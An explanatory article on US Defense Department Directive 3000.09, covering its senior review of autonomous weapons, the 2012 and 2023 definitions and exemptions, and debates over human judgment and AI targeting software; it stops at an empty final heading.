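# Senior Review of Autonomous Weapons under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

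## What the directive is and why the Pentagon wrote it

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the Pentagon's internal rule on weapons that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets with little or no human involvement. It covers them from design through testing to use in combat. Its best-known provision is the senior review, an extra layer of approval for certain autonomous weapons. Three named senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operations. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) (the 2012 text), took effect on 21 November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) (the 2023 text) replaced it on 25 January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026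 ordered an update, but the 2023 text is still the published rule.

The directive classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select targets and engage (attack) them with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only what an operator has already chosen, either individual targets or a specific group of them.

### An order inside one department

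A directive is an order from the department's leadership to the department. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 text as Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text in the same post. Congress passed neither, so the directive is not a statute, and no court or outside agency enforces it. Its opening paragraphs list whom it binds: the Secretary's own staff, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and every other organisation within the department. It affects manufacturers only because the department is their customer. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a response to the 2023 text from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not cover the CIA and that the United States has no government-wide policy on these weapons.

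The directive's weakness is that the office that signs it can also rewrite it, and can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The department's leadership could drop the review altogether, but the law of war and the statutes that govern the department would still bind its officials.

The Secretary of Defense, a civilian member of the president's cabinet, heads the department, and the Deputy Secretary is second in command. Below them are under secretaries, each responsible for a field. The senior review involves the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Research and Engineering, and for Acquisition and Sustainment. The last two posts date from 2018, when the department split the post of Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, which the 2012 text names. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the country's highest-ranking military officer, and the Vice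 Chairman is the second. Both are advisers and do not command forces in the field. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments develop and buy most weapons, and the combatant commands use them. An executive order of September 2025 gave the department a secondary title, the Department of War, so recent papers may use either name.

### The 2012 text and the worry behind it

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger then working as a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the group that drafted the 2012 text. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he dates his involvement in the debate over autonomous weapons to 2008 and sums up the policy by saying it "doesn't ban them".

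The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The 2012 text defines failures broadly to include human error, software coding errors, communications trouble, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". So the drafters were thinking more about accidents and sabotage than about machines with purposes of their own. Such accidents had already happened with older automated weapons. Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

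The Pentagon was under pressure at the time to use more autonomy. An early notice of the 2012 text by the Federation of American Scientists also cited a report from the previous summer in which the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the department to use autonomy "more aggressively". In the Carnegie Council talk *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explained part of the attraction and part of the danger. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so someone must program in advance what the aircraft does when it loses contact. It could fly home, keep taking pictures, strike targets that its operators had already planned, or attack something new such as a mobile missile launcher. For semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, the 2012 text requires designers to ensure that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon does not select and engage targets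 that no authorised operator had chosen.

In the talk, Scharre also worried about speed. Automated trading programs have interacted in unexpected ways and crashed share prices within minutes. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading, but no comparable authority can halt a war. Scharre gave the talk in 2018, six years after the drafting, so it is better evidence of what he thought then than of what his group discussed. However, a Council on Foreign Relations article also describes the directive's aim as reducing accidents, including those that might lead to unintended conflict or escalation.

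Scharre told C4ISRNET for *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive sets out how the department should think through and review such weapons, but does not give overarching policy guidance. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to keep humans in charge of lethal decisions, nonetheless cited the directive favourably in April 2013 as the first public policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

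### An extra approval on top of the ordinary ones

Under the 2023 text, a part of the department that wants to develop an autonomous weapon submits it to the Under Secretary for Policy for senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman review it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. Both reviews check the weapon against a list of conditions on human judgment, safety, testing and law. Four kinds of use are exempt, including the supervised defence of bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

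The 2023 text calls the senior approvals "supplementary" to the requirements in other policies, so they don't replace the approvals that any weapon needs. A weapon exempt from senior review still goes through the normal acquisition system, in which officials decide whether to fund a programme and let it move to its next stage. The testing rules also apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not the three officials review it. Developers must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes.

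The heads of the military departments and defence agencies must also ensure that lawyers separately review whether each weapon the department intends to acquire or modify is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. The lawyers must judge whether forces can use the weapon within those limits, which depends heavily on where they use it. In the Carnegie Council talk, Scharre gives the example of an autonomous vessel that hunts submarines. A large metal object under water is not a hospital or a school, but the same degree of autonomy would be very hard to justify in a crowded city. For a weapon that needs the senior review, the reviewers must confirm that a preliminary legal review exists before formal development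 and a completed one before fielding.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, goes further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an article on myths about the policy. He argues that the conditions in the senior review only collect requirements that every weapon must already meet. If he is right, the review adds little to what the department checks, but it does add senior officials who must be satisfied.

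### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's most discussed sentence requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. This wording is the same in both versions. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary on the new version, Scharre (2023) notes that the phrase had become central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and that changing it would have been very significant.

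Neither text defines "appropriate". Frank Kendall, who was one of the reviewers under the 2012 text as under secretary for acquisition, acknowledged this in an interview for Scharre's *Army of None*. He asked whether the human intervention should be "the actual act of employing the lethality" or the acceptance of the rules by which the machine identifies something as hostile. He did not have an answer and thought it would vary with the setting.

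According to Horowitz, human judgment means that a person makes an informed decision before the use of force and is accountable for it. That person does not have to watch the weapon fire. His clearest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it, but when too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Both the commander who authorised its use and the operator who switched it to automatic mode exercised judgment.

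Horowitz then considers cases with less supervision. In the first, a pilot launches a future air-to-air missile into an area where communications do not work. The missile turns on its seeker, identifies a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz sees no difference in accountability from today's radar-guided missiles, since a commander authorised the force and a pilot fired. A robotic aircraft ordered to hunt enemy bombers is a harder case, where the last human decision is the commander's choice to send it on that mission, after testing has shown that it can recognise bombers accurately. An autonomous tank is harder still because it could meet such a variety of things on land, and he expects it would need much more oversight and a narrower mission.

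Horowitz helped to write the rule and wants the services to adopt autonomy faster, so he has a stake in this reading, but the text supports it on the main point. The directive sets out how weapons that select and engage targets without further operator intervention can be approved. If "appropriate levels of human judgment" required a person to consent to each shot, no such weapon could pass review. The standard does limit the weapon after launch, because it must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and must otherwise stop or obtain further input. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

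The remaining dispute is over how far removed from the strike the human decision may be. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the US government has consistently opposed because, Horowitz explains, it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. Scharre's experience in Afghanistan shows why the distance matters. A girl of five or six, herding goats, scouted his sniper team's position for the Taliban. The law of war sets no minimum age for a combatant, and in Scharre's view it would have permitted the team to shoot her, but none of them considered it. A commander who authorises a mission hours earlier can decide whether it is lawful and worthwhile, but cannot make that kind of judgment about a person nobody has seen yet. Decisions made close to the event can also be poor. The introduction to Schneider's 2026 interview with Horowitz, *Autonomous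 Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes the real risk as less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

Many people, including military officers, have believed that the directive requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each engagement. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave examples in a 2022 paper, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Two months later General Mike Murray, who headed Army Futures Command, described a human decision before any lethal effect on a person as a line well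 within current policy, and the outlet that reported his remarks called it official. Allen writes that neither the directive nor any other department policy contains such a rule. He adds that the directive expressly exempted the counter-drone applications Pelini was discussing from senior review.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2012 or 2023 version of the directive. Horowitz says his office left it out of the 2023 version on purpose. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz found that many people inside the Pentagon thought it did, while advocacy groups suspected the department of "stockpiling killer robots in the basement".

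Senior leaders bear some of the blame. Robert Work, Deputy Secretary from 2014 to 2017, said in 2016, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", then immediately made an exception for things that move faster than human reaction time. In his interview with Scharre, he insisted that there would always be a man or woman in the loop, but he considered a person to be in the loop even if they fired a missile into a general area and let it choose which vehicle to hit. If the phrase covers that case, a listener learns very little from it, which is why Horowitz would drop it. He would keep it for nuclear weapons, where the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions.

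The misreading probably also survives because the directive gives officers a good reason to keep a human in the decision. A weapon whose operator selects the targets can avoid the senior review, while one that selects its own targets usually needs three signatures on two separate occasions. An officer who wanted to avoid the extra process could easily come to think the directive required a human to decide.

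### The reissue of January 2023

The simplest reason for the new version was that the Department of Defense (2012) text was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued, cancelled or certified it. Change 1, dated 8 May 2017, had already updated the text's references. In 2023 Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", as Breaking Defense reported.

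Officials also cited advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, according to the department's news story *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The 2012 text still assigned duties to an under secretary whose post no longer existed. It predated the ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which opened in 2022. Horowitz had raised gaps of this kind before the rewrite, in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In his later article, he also cites confusion over what the directive required and the war in Ukraine, where jamming of remotely piloted drones showed the value of weapons that need no communications link.

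An unnamed official told Garamone that the update was "a clarification, not a major change", and according to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters on the day of release that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the new version revises the old policy without radically changing it, but judged it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

The description is accurate for the human-judgment standard, the core definition of an autonomous weapon and the basic two-stage review, but less so for some narrower provisions. The 2023 text widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Scharre also noticed softer wording in the general testing rule, where measures that once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected now need only "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. Another rule became stricter, as the new text limits where a weapon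 may operate, while the earlier text limited only the time. The largest practical change may have been to the process for getting a review. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 text it was not clear to a programme office whom to talk to or how to start one. The 2023 text supplied an address for requests, a flowchart and a standing Working Group to prepare the reviews and advise on whether a weapon needs one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association read those additions as a "green light", since managers could now see which requirements they had to meet to proceed.

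## Which weapons count as autonomous

A programme manager must first work out whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, because only autonomous weapons can need the senior review. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects the target and the weapon does everything else. It is autonomous if it can select the target itself, even when an operator is watching and could call off the attack.

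Under the 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may do a lot by itself, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself onto the target.

The quality of the software therefore doesn't affect the classification. A drone with excellent image recognition that waits for a person to choose the target is semi-autonomous, while a crude device that homes in on any radar signal it picks up is autonomous. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition covers mundane, decades-old systems as well as futuristic ones. The definition would arguably also cover naval mines, which explode when a ship triggers them, without anyone's involvement, but the department excluded mines by name.

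In 2011, the British Ministry of Defence instead defined autonomous systems by their ability to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* reads this as requiring something close to self-awareness. An approval rule based on that definition would have covered almost no weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the American definition the most commonly cited one, but add that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. A spectrum probably describes the engineering better, but an approval rule needs a threshold for which weapons require review.

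### What changed in the wording

| Term | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Can select and engage targets without further intervention by a "human operator" | The same, with "operator" |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that a "human operator" has selected | The same, with "operator" |
| Operator | A person who operates a weapon system | A person who operates a platform or weapon system |
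| Specific target group | No definition | A "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or a particular model |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or specific group is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target or specific group for engagement |

The 2017 amendment to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) left the glossary unchanged, so the new wordings date from 2023.

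Dropping "human" from "human operator" changes little, because both glossaries define an operator as a person. Scharre jokes that nobody needs to worry about "bots controlling bots". But the definition of an autonomous weapon now depends more on the glossary. If a later version redefined "operator" to include software, the definition would mean something quite different even though its wording stayed the same.

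Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because the term had caused considerable confusion. Under the 2012 text, a service could have argued that all tanks of one model in a valley formed a specific target group, and that a weapon sent to hunt for them was only semi-autonomous. The 2023 text rules out that argument.

The new definition of target selection is harder to assess. The 2012 directive defined it as determining that a target is to be engaged, which is a decision. The 2023 directive defines it as identifying a target for engagement, which sounds more like recognition, and software can do that. Suppose a program marks a truck as hostile and recommends a strike, and an officer approves it. Under the 2012 wording, the officer selected the truck. Under the 2023 wording, one could argue that the program selected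 it and the officer only consented. If the department read the text that way, much targeting software would count as selecting targets.

That reading doesn't fit the rest of the glossary. Under the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, the machine may identify "potential targets" while the operator keeps "the decision to select", so selection is still a decision. Scharre, who commented only on the most significant changes, did not discuss this one. The new wording could also have the opposite effect, by reducing what a person has to do. An operator who picks out a vehicle on a screen has identified a target for engagement, but may not have decided much.

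### Missiles, loitering munitions and jammed drones

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch. Some types launch before the seeker, the sensor that finds the target, has locked on. Both versions of the directive class these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are ones an operator selected.

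When a crew selects a tank and fires, the missile has no record of which tank they chose. It attacks whatever matches its programming in the patch of ground its sensors cover, and the crew's timing and aim make it likely that the chosen tank is the only match. If the missile hits another vehicle that drives into the patch, the engagement is unintended, but the missile is still a semi-autonomous weapon. If a crew fires the same missile into a valley where they only expect to find tanks, nobody has selected a target, and the use is autonomous. Robert Work's example of a person who fires into a general area and lets the missile choose a vehicle could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether that person had already selected a particular group of vehicles.

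A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* does not count one as autonomous under the directive if it waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has already designated. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, instead detects radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The directive's 2023 text strengthens that case, because whoever launches such a weapon against any radar in an area has chosen a place and a class of target, not a specific target group. A similar American weapon for attacking enemy air defences would need the senior review. Its operators could defend the label "semi-autonomous"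 if they had located one particular radar and launched when no other was likely to be transmitting nearby.

An anti-ship missile that picks one ship out of a group can count as semi-autonomous if a person selected the group. The 2023 text gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group, so once a person has selected the flotilla, the missile can compare the ships and attack the largest. If the missile is sent to find any destroyer of a certain class in a strait, it is autonomous, because a particular model doesn't count as a specific target group.

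Jamming complicates the classification of drones, because the operator may have selected a target or target group before the link broke. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target after losing contact, but only after a person had piloted the weapon and selected the target. This is terminal guidance, one of the permitted semi-autonomous functions. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could then adjust their flight without a signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. This too looks semi-autonomous if each group was discrete, such as the aircraft parked on one apron.

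A drone that loses its link before anyone has selected a target, and then finds one, is autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has described the Russian V2U in roughly these terms. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating troops without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. An observer on the ground can't distinguish a drone finishing an attack that a person ordered from one that found its own target. Telling them apart requires a record of what the operator did earlier, which outsiders rarely have.

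The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets on their own if they lost their communications link. The 2023 version dropped that rule. Instead, it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to find and attack targets on its own once jamming starts has such a mode, so it needs approval. Designers of drones without such a mode no longer have a specific duty to prevent this behaviour, although the general rules on preventing failures still apply.

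The same clause applies to systems with several modes. Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, can both operate with more or less autonomy. Scharre reads the 2023 wording as confirming that one autonomous mode is enough to bring a weapon into the review, though the exemption for supervised defence covers much of what these systems do.

### "Can" and "intended"

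The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The same hardware can meet both definitions, because the first describes its abilities and the second describes how people plan to use it.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, come close to counting as autonomous. Just Security reports that they can recognise and track targets, coordinate as a swarm and carry out a whole mission, and that Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each engagement. If forces use them that way, the drones are semi-autonomous in practice. Removing the approval step would make them autonomous,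 and might require only a change to the software settings and standing orders.

Under the 2023 flowchart, a weapon can proceed without senior review if the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, whatever else it could do. This makes sense because if the test were what a weapon can do, almost every homing missile would count as autonomous, since each can hit something that nobody selected. Reviewers would then spend their time on weapons that forces have used for decades.

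Because the classification depends on a promise about future use, a service could keep a capable weapon out of the review by promising to limit its use. The 2023 directive has two safeguards. Acquisition rules must require officials to document any finding that a weapon needs no senior review. Combatant commanders must also ensure that their forces don't use or modify a weapon in a way that would need senior approval without obtaining it. The second safeguard matters more because it applies after the weapon is in the field, but it relies on the commander who may have the strongest reason to switch on an unapproved autonomous mode when the enemy is jamming the radio link.

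### Software that proposes targets

A lot of military AI combines reports from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted messages and proposes targets for a person to approve, without ever steering a weapon. Software that only proposes targets does not need senior review, whether or not it is part of a weapon system. If it is part of one, proposing targets is a permitted semi-autonomous function, and the directive's rules on testing and human judgment still apply. If it is separate, none of the directive's rules apply, because the 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion that the 2012 text did not have. Other department policies may still cover it.

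This boundary is not always easy to find. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform that fuses data from many sensors, recommends actions and can assign tasks to connected equipment, including autonomous weapons. If such a platform passed a target to a weapon and the weapon attacked without a human decision in between, the two together would be selecting and engaging targets without an operator, and it would be hard to defend treating them as separate.

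If a person approves each target but does so quickly, the approval may not count as selecting the target. Neither version of the directive sets a minimum time for the decision or requires the operator to have information beyond what the software shows. One test is whether removing the approval step would change which targets the force attacks. It would if operators sometimes reject proposals for reasons the software did not supply. If they accept every proposal within seconds, the force would attack the same targets without them.

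Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that a newer kind of software, agents built on large language models, makes the second situation more likely. These agents can break a goal into steps, direct sensors to collect more data and decide when to consult a person. In one of her examples, a drone feed shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted message requests fuel for a number of trucks that doesn't match. The agent can treat the mismatch as significant and work out what it means before an officer sees the result. The officer can judge whether a strike makes sense given the agent's interpretation, but is poorly placed to judge whether that interpretation is correct.

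There is less evidence that forces already work this way. Davidovic cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She also cites a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, and the use of language models in the 2026 war in Iran. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far data-fusion agents have got in practice, and that there is no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language model. Just Security also reports that AI in the Iran war automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired. These are reasons to expect the problem, but showing that approvals had become a formality would require figures on how long operators took and how often they refused.

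A reasonable objection to Davidovic's argument is that influence alone can't turn a person's choice into a machine's. Hepworth and colleagues observe that a system which shows commanders a combined picture influences their decisions, but so does every other piece of information they receive. The important factor seems to be whether the person can still question the interpretation and has time to do so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a similar proposal for a standard of "mindful" human control, which would require deliberate, conscious judgment rather than a reflexive click.

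An operator who approves targets by reflex would probably still count as selecting them under the directive, because the operator formally keeps the decision. The weapon could still fail the separate requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment, which also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. But the senior reviewers do not examine semi-autonomous weapons, so the service that wants the weapon and the ordinary acquisition and testing officials decide whether a hurried approval is enough when it is the only safeguard.

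### Whether to change the definitions

The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. In response, Just Security's article argues for keeping the categories and tightening them in two places.

The directive's term "specific target group" is unclear. In the article's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does and its attack violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

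The existing limits on time and area help only partly, because the swarm may be within both when it finds a lone tank. The department could close the gap by requiring that a sensor follow the group continuously after a person selects it, or by making the selection expire after a set time. Either rule would classify some useful weapons as autonomous, and the services would presumably object.

The other proposal concerns AI agents that plan and carry out steps across an operation. The article argues that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which would make definitions that cover one weapon system at a time harder to apply. Its remedy is less specific, asking only that the Pentagon account for such software and state which systems belong in which category. It argues more broadly that Congress, companies and other governments need a common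 vocabulary, and cites the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

One argument for leaving the directive's text alone is that its basic test has lasted well. The test depends on who selects the target, so it applies to both the Harpy and a drone with the latest image recognition. In his 2022 paper for the think tank CSIS, Allen saw "no need for a broad rewrite" and wrote that the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, agreed. He did want some changes, because officials had begun using terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems" that no policy defined. Other governments have adopted similar definitions, as Hepworth and colleagues note, so a major change could also disrupt the vocabulary they share.

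The Under Secretary for Policy can already issue guidance on implementing the directive. Guidance could settle the case of the scattered tanks without reopening the definitions, although it would do less for public understanding if the department kept it internal. Reopening the definitions is also risky for those who want them tighter, because the memorandum's stated purpose is to "responsibly accelerate" the military use of AI. A looser definition of "specific target group" would remove weapons from senior review even if the review did not change.

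## Autonomous weapons that need no senior review

An autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it fits one of the exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 version of the directive, or if the directive doesn't cover it. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements.

### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense excludes seven categories from the directive: cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapons. Some of these hardly need a rule on autonomy, since an unguided bomb doesn't select targets and a person guides a wire-guided missile. But cyber capabilities, like mines, can attack something that no operator chose. Malicious code can spread through a network and disable every machine of a certain type, selecting its own targets much as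 a radar-hunting drone does. The directive gives no reason for excluding such code. Allen's 2022 paper for CSIS calls cyber weapons exempt, which understates the exclusion because the standard of appropriate human judgment doesn't apply to them either.

The directive also does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone, however autonomous, until someone arms it. Human Rights Watch notes that critics said early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as surveillance aircraft. The 2023 text requires senior review of an autonomous weapon made by modifying an existing system, unless an exemption applies.

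### The four exemptions, old and new

| Use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on an unmanned platform they must not attack newly selected targets after losing communications | Exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously |
| Supervised defence of bases and platforms with people, against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt for any target except humans | Exempt for materiel targets, and now includes networked defence |
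| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Needs senior review | Exempt for materiel targets |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |

A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than people could handle one by one. "Supervised" means that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) transcribes a January 2024 think-tank event at which Horowitz gave the protection of an American base from many simultaneous missile strikes as his example of an exempt use. The exemption makes sense because people on the base could die if the defence waited for a human to choose each target.

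Networked defence weakens human supervision. Scharre reads the 2012 text as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as the people it protects, so that someone could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text allows it to be somewhere else. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may still fire when the network has failed, the remote operator can't see or give orders, and no supervisor is on site. The text is less definite, because the exemption covers weapons designed to let an operator intervene but has no rule for what they should do when the operator loses the link. A service could probably claim the exemption whether it made the weapon hold its fire out of caution or keep shooting because it expected the enemy to jam the network just before a missile attack.

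The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new, and looser than the one for defending people. Scharre points out that it lacks the limit to local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for protection. If it wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval.

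Kallenborn probably overstates this, because an operator must be able to stop the cannon, and a service that sent the dog towards the tanks would struggle to call the result defence. However, the wording does not require an attack to be under way. It is also odd that the looser terms apply when nobody's life depends on the defence. At the CSIS event, Allen said the Pentagon could accept losing the uncrewed systems it wanted to field in the thousands. The best argument for the exemption is that an operator far away may not have time to select each attacker for a vehicle with no crew, and senior officials might not have time to review the defensive gun on every model.

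The 2012 text allowed supervised weapons to select any target except humans, while the 2023 text allows only "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre considers the two equivalent in substance. Kallenborn objected that enemy tanks tend to have people inside, but the old wording also allowed weapons to select crewed tanks, because selecting a tank doesn't count as selecting its crew. This mattered less in 2012 because the exempt weapons could fire only to intercept certain attacks. Now a supervised weapon guarding an uncrewed boat could fire on a crewed one that comes too close. The exemption's limit to materiel would not protect civilians aboard, though the law of war still would.

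### Five weapons on the flow chart

The flow chart in the 2023 text presents the exemptions as four yes-or-no questions. The first is whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon, or whether the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The others cover the remaining three exemptions. A weapon goes to senior review only if all four answers are no. Otherwise it proceeds through the ordinary acquisition process. If the reviewers refuse approval, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The table assumes that no earlier senior approval covers the weapon.

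| Weapon | Deciding answer | 2023 text | 2012 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship | Supervised defence of a crewed platform | Exempt | Exempt |
| Counter-drone gun at a base | Supervised defence of an installation with people | Exempt against attacks | Exempt against attacks |
| Armed robotic boat escorting an uncrewed vessel | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel | Exempt | Senior review |
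| Jammer that chooses which transmitters to jam | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |
| Perimeter gun that selects people | No exemption fits | Senior review | Senior review |

The Phalanx is already in service, but a new gun like it would be an autonomous weapon in its automatic mode. It would be exempt from senior review when protecting a crewed ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The 2012 directive required senior approval for mounting such a gun on an uncrewed ship, but the 2023 version does not. Both versions require approval for using it ashore to hunt vehicles.

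Whether the counter-drone gun needs senior review depends on what the drones are doing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a surge in unauthorised flights over American bases and fears that foreign powers are using them for surveillance. A drone that hovers and takes pictures isn't obviously making a time-critical or saturation attack, so a gun meant to select and shoot down such drones by itself would arguably need the review, even though the Secretary of Defense is pressing officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster. The base could avoid the question by having an operator select each drone.

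The jammer is the only one of the five that is exempt as an autonomous weapon with no supervisor. Its exemption depends on the kind of force it applies, not on what happens afterwards. If it cuts a drone's control link and the drone falls on a house, the jammer has still applied non-lethal, non-kinetic force. In 2012 the Department of Defense gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of such force. The word "some" was important because the same document's glossary counted anti-radiation weapons, which home in on radar transmitters, as electronic attack. A missile that blows up a radar applies kinetic force, so this exemption has never covered it.

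For the perimeter gun, the answer to all four questions is no, so it needs senior review. Having a guard who watches it and can stop it doesn't exempt it, because it targets people. The directive doesn't ban it, though. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, complains that the directive distinguishes them from weapons that target equipment mainly by loosening the rules for the latter. The service could avoid the review by having the guard select each person before the gun fires. The gun would then be semi-autonomous, and the answer to the first question would be yes.

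### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

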